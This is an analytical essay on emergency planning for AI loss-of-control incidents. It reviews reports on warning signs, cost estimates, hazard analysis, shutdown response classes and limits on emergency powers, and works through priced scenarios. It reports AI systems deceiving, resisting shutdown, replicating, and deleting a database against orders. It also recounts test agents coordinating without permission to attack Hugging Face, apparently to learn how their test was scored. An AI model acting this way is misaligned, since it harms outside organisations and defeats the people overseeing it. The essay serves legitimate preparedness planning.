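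Unlike a failing pump, a criminal using an AI model can pick the weakest target and change methods when defences improve, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe three exercises built around this kind of misuse. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals exploited a fictional government-backed model for cyber attacks.

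Finally, one model can run in thousands of places, so the same fault can appear in all of them. In the first section's example of 100 independent sites, each with a yearly chance of failure of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 40 years was about 33%. If all 100 depend on one model and fail together, the chance falls to 0.4%, but no working site is left to help the others. However, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can correct every copy at once, which it can't do with open-weight models.

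For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to a nuclear plant's ten-mile emergency planning zone is probably a list of the services that depend on the model or that it could reach.

### Definitions and warning signs

Early proposals chose scenarios mostly by judgement. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined three scenarios it considered plausible, including loss of control. It borrowed from fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come.

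Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) went further in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. They point to warning signs that researchers have already found in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. On this basis, they recommend ways to detect, escalate and contain an incident. For example, AI developers would write and rehearse escalation procedures, and governments would consider making incident reports mandatory.

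This gives planners a mechanism to look for, but the definition doesn't specify how large the consequences must be or how long they must last. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The warning signs are also hard to interpret because they come largely from developers' own tests, which outsiders check only to a limited extent, and because a model may behave differently once people are using it.

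The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds a severity scale. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there are few ways to contain large-scale harm. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, so a plan triggered only by a sudden event might never be activated, even as people lose the ability to intervene.

### Pricing the scenarios

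Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, tried to estimate how large these events might be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios with enough detail about causes. They kept the 12 whose economic cost they could estimate. The table shows nine of them, including four that end in human extinction.

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost |
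|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals from financial systems | The scenario's own wording, "billions of dollars" | $3 billion |
| AI email assistants make people more anxious | American medical costs of anxiety | $6.3 billion a year |
| AI systems running the grid cause blackouts | 5–15% of American and EU electricity missing for three months | $2.3 trillion |
| An AI system locks administrators out of American infrastructure | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion |
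| An AI system helps terrorists release pathogens | Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | The world's wealth, and Posner's earlier estimate | $543.5 trillion |

The team then sorted events into three degrees. A "Deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to stop, as when an AI coding agent deleted a company's database after being told not to change anything. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as with human extinction. The line between the first two is about $1.4 billion in losses. The team took the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 American risk assessment used to count a cyber attack on data as a national event, and adjusted it for inflation.

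A planner can use the $1.4 billion threshold to decide which incidents need a national plan, but the method has weaknesses. Stix and colleagues deliberately gave no likelihoods. Their collection shows which scenarios people have written about in detail, and these may not be the most likely ones. Extinction makes up a third of the concrete scenarios partly because, as they acknowledge, it is unusually easy to assign a dollar value to.

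The estimates are also very rough. The cost of the infrastructure scenario ranges from $1.3 trillion to $25.4 trillion, depending on which hurricane the team scaled up. For a pandemic that kills 2 to 2.8 billion people, they valued each life at $50,000 and got $120 trillion. At the $10 million per life used earlier for nuclear evacuations, the same deaths would come to about 50 times the world's wealth, which is too large a sum to help anyone set a budget.

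A less obvious problem is that the team's chart of severity against persistence (how hard the harm is to stop) uses the same cost figure for both, so every scenario falls on a diagonal line. The chart therefore can't distinguish a brief, ruinous blackout from a minor nuisance that nobody can remove. Planners need that distinction because the blackout calls for generators, while the nuisance calls for technicians who can find the AI system.

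### Deriving scenarios from failures of control

Engineers in aviation and the car industry use a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find out how a system could become unsafe, even when every part works as designed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company. The analysis has four stages:

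1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what can give orders to each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each order, ask whether harm could follow if nobody gave it, if somebody gave it wrongly, if it came at the wrong time, or if it lasted for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each of these failures might happen.

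An emergency planner could apply this to an order for a cloud company to switch off servers running an AI agent. The order might never come because no official has clear authority to give it. It might name the wrong servers and take down a hospital's records. It might arrive after the agent has moved, or the company might switch the servers back on before anyone has found the agent's other copies. Each of these four scenarios suggests something to fix without requiring planners to guess what an AI system wants.

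Mylius proposes that AI companies share the scenarios they find with governments, which could use them in response plans and exercises. Finding scenarios need not take much staff time. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's systems. If Google had known about these defects earlier, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

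However, STPA doesn't rank its results by probability or loss, and it can produce many of them. The third stage alone has 96 questions when there are 24 possible orders. Analysts also need an accurate map of the company's internal arrangements, which outsiders rarely have. Mylius tested the method on one invented system and recommends trying it on a real one.

### Matching the response to the damage

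*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) starts from what responders could do. It first separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan is useless for the second kind, so the paper recommends making such incidents less likely, for instance by fitting power stations with physical shutdown switches that no software can bypass.

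For the first kind, the response depends on the cause. If AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers can separate them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If an AI system is working against its operators, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The paper has three classes of response:

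| Class | What responders would restrict or shut down |
|---|---|
| 0 | Individual systems, up to a single data centre |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, networks or autonomous robots |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure such as electricity, despite catastrophic side effects |

Officials would move to a higher class once the incident had done roughly as much damage as the response itself would cause. Suppose that shutting down a network would cost $50 billion. If the incident ends by itself after $10 billion of damage, officials never order the shutdown. If the damage reaches $50 billion and they then shut the network down, the total is about $100 billion. That is the worst result possible under this rule, and it is twice what they would have paid if they had known at the start how bad the incident would get.

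But the rule works only if officials can see the damage as it happens, know what a shutdown would cost, and can still stop the AI system. The last condition is doubtful for a system that spreads. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system becomes independent but before it sets up backups. This is probably the easiest time to stop the system, but it may have done almost no damage by then. A better trigger would also include how far the system had spread, for example whether unauthorised copies were running at more than one company.

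The paper leaves out how to detect and verify an incident and how countries would coordinate, and it acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear. A planner would need to settle all of these questions before ordering a Class 1 response.

The proposals are more useful together than separately. STPA can identify how control might fail, Apollo's method gives a rough estimate of the failure's size, and Gruetzemacher's classes show what a response might cost. None of them estimates how likely the failure is.

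### What the attack on Hugging Face shows

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

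As the previous section described, Anthropic's test agents also reached an outside organisation when they submitted unfinished visa applications to the US State Department.

People who worry about much larger events can reasonably say that the Hugging Face attack settled some earlier doubts. Large numbers of agents coordinated without permission and attacked a real organisation. Their developer didn't connect them to the attack until nine days after it began on July 11. A 24-hour or 15-day reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers the incident is little help during that period. The victim may be the first to call for help, so a plan should cover attacks of unknown origin. According to the Cato Institute, one AI company employee speculated at a conference in October that similar swarms could take hospital systems offline.

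Sceptics can point out that much more would still have to go wrong. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which is very different from trying to survive a shutdown or seize a power grid. OpenAI had also put them in a test of hacking skills. To cause a long blackout, agents would have to reach the grid's control systems and do damage that engineers couldn't quickly repair by hand.

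The number of small incidents doesn't settle this disagreement. Suppose that two incidents a year cause at least $10 million of damage, and that losses follow the power law from the section on worst-case planning. The expected frequency of larger incidents depends on $\alpha$, which sets how quickly losses become rarer as they grow:

| $\alpha$ | Loss of at least $10 billion | Loss of at least $10 trillion |
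|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Once in 16 years | Once in 500 years |
| 1 | Once in 500 years | Once in 500,000 years |
| 1.5 | Once in 16,000 years | Once in 500 million years |

Nobody has enough data to choose among these rows, and the law may not hold if the largest disasters require abilities that current systems lack. The July attack is good evidence that agents can break out of a test and attack somebody else, but we can't use it to estimate how often a catastrophe would happen.

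Planners can learn more by recording how far each incident gets. They could note whether the agents left the test environment, entered another organisation's systems, kept running after someone tried to stop them, or moved to another country. If incidents start to reach the later steps, planners should prepare for larger ones, even if the yearly count stays the same.

### AI as a normal technology

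Some sceptics would rather not plan for an AI catastrophe as a separate hazard. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find and correct problems. They regard catastrophes caused by an AI system's own goals as speculative. They favour general resilience, meaning defences that limit harm whatever its source. For example, a filter that catches fraudulent emails works whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

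They also object to policies that would keep powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted developers. Those policies could make society more fragile, because a failure at one developer would then affect everybody.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also recommends resilience and risk management, but as parts of a national strategy for competing in AI. A country that recovers quickly from AI failures can presumably risk using more AI.

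For a county planner, the argument for resilience is strong for the same reasons as the argument for capability-based planning, and people don't have to agree about future AI to accept it.

But resilience doesn't give anyone the authority to switch off an AI agent in a data centre abroad. The July attack also weakens the argument from slow adoption, since Hugging Face had not chosen to let those agents into its systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better ordinary security is the remedy for such attacks too. They may be right about most incidents, but they would have little reason to oppose a list of people to call at each AI developer, because it takes so little effort to compile.

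### Emergency powers

The Cato Institute, as mentioned in the previous section, worries that governors will use emergency powers on AI too readily. Planning for AI catastrophes could add to this risk by making such powers seem normal, and the public might well support using them. In a poll that Cato cites, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely.

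Cato's examples come from Covid-19. Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that allowed indefinite extensions of an emergency, until the state's supreme court struck it down. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. For AI, Cato proposes these limits:

- A technical body independent of the company involved would confirm a specific kind of incident, such as an AI system disrupting the power grid. Public anxiety or a company's unverified internal warning would not be enough.
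- A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- Declarations would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
- The law would list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

These limits seem sensible, particularly for anything like Gruetzemacher's Class 2 response, in which the government could cause a disaster. They are also a reason to choose narrow scenarios, such as copies of an agent running on rented servers. A plan for that scenario justifies orders about those servers, while a plan for "an AI emergency" could justify almost any order.

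The independent finding is the hardest limit to reconcile with a fast incident. An expert body might confirm a grid failure within hours, but a system that was spreading quietly would not yet have caused any disruption to confirm. Cato says its limits would still let a governor act in the first hours of a real crisis. A state could make this explicit by allowing a short, reversible order, such as a 72-hour pause of named servers, on weaker evidence and reserving broader powers for confirmed harm. If the state also ruled out taking over a data centre, it would need another way to deal with an owner who refused to cooperate, perhaps an urgent court order.

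### Three scenarios worked through

The example below is an illustration, not a forecast, and most of its figures are invented. There are four questions for each scenario: Does evidence support the mechanism? Have there been precursors? How large would the loss be? Would a response need capabilities that no other plan provides?

| | Contained company incident | Regional outage | System that can't be shut down across borders |
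|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A test agent breaks into another company, and its developer stops it within days | An AI agent cuts off payments or power for three days | Copies keep running in several countries despite orders to stop them |
| Evidence for the mechanism | Strong | Moderate | Limited, mainly warning signs in tests |
| Precursors | The July attack | Break-ins by agents, and blackouts caused by human hackers | Unauthorised coordination among agents |
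| Loss | $20 million | $5–7 billion for a power cut | $13 trillion, but very uncertain |
| Abilities no other plan supplies | Few | Finding and stopping the agent | Many, including shutdowns coordinated between countries |
| Result | Detailed planning, mostly by companies | Detailed planning for relief, contingency planning for stopping the agent | Contingency planning and monitoring |

If a contained incident at a company happens once a year and good preparation would halve the loss, a plan is worth up to $10 million a year. For much less than that, AI developers could keep staff on call, preserve records of what their agents do, and rehearse with the national cybersecurity agency. The government's role is small because the company controls the system.

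**Regional outage.** Apollo's method values undelivered electricity at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. In a three-day outage, a region of about five million people that uses 1.5% of American electricity would go without about 480,000 megawatt-hours. The resulting loss of about $4.8 billion to $7.2 billion is well above the $1.4 billion threshold for a national incident. Plans for storms and ordinary cyber attacks already cover most of the relief work. For a payments failure, Chatham House suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators.

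Only the work of finding and stopping the agent is new. If this work restored power a day sooner, it would save about $2 billion. Contacts and a yearly exercise costing $100,000 would be worthwhile if the yearly chance of such an outage was above one in 20,000. A specialist team costing $2 million a year would be worthwhile if the chance was above one in 1,000. The example assumes a chance between these two figures, so this work gets contingency planning.

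**System that can't be shut down across borders.** This scenario uses Apollo's estimate of the loss from a paralysis of American infrastructure. Suppose a plan would avoid 1% of that loss, or $130 billion. A contingency plan with a named lead official, agreed contacts abroad and drafted legal orders, at $2 million a year, would be worth its cost if the scenario's yearly chance were above one in 65,000. A standing international team with regular tests might cost $100 million a year, so the chance would need to be above one in 1,300.

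In the forecasting study described earlier, the sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI was about one in 64,000 a year, and the concerned group's was about one in 350. Both groups were forecasting a different event from the one considered here, so the comparison is loose. It suggests that both groups could accept the contingency plan, though the sceptics only barely, and that only the concerned group would pay for the standing team.

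Officials can practise for such an extreme case without a detailed plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response.

Different answers to the four questions would change these results:

- If several years passed without an agent reaching an outside organisation, companies could reduce their preparations to contingency planning.
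- If an AI agent caused even a few hours' outage, the evidence for the mechanism would become strong, and the specialist team would be easier to justify. If engineers could restore power by hand just as quickly with the agent still running, the team would add nothing.
- If a system kept running for days after its developer and the cloud companies had tried to stop it, the cross-border scenario would deserve detailed planning.
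- If no available measure would stop such a system, planners should only monitor for precursors and spend the rest of the money on prevention and general resilience.

The side effects of a shutdown also matter. If shutting down networks would avoid $130 billion of damage but cause $200 billion, officials shouldn't order it, and the plan is useful only if it includes a cheaper option.

For the cross-border scenario, the share of the loss that a plan could avoid is even more uncertain than the loss. Across Apollo's range of losses, the chance at which the contingency plan breaks even runs from about one in 6,400 to one in 127,000, but the share avoided could be zero. Cloud companies in two countries could test the plan by trying to find and stop a harmless program that had copied itself between their systems. If that took them a month, the planner would know that the contacts and legal orders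 would not yet prevent much of the loss.
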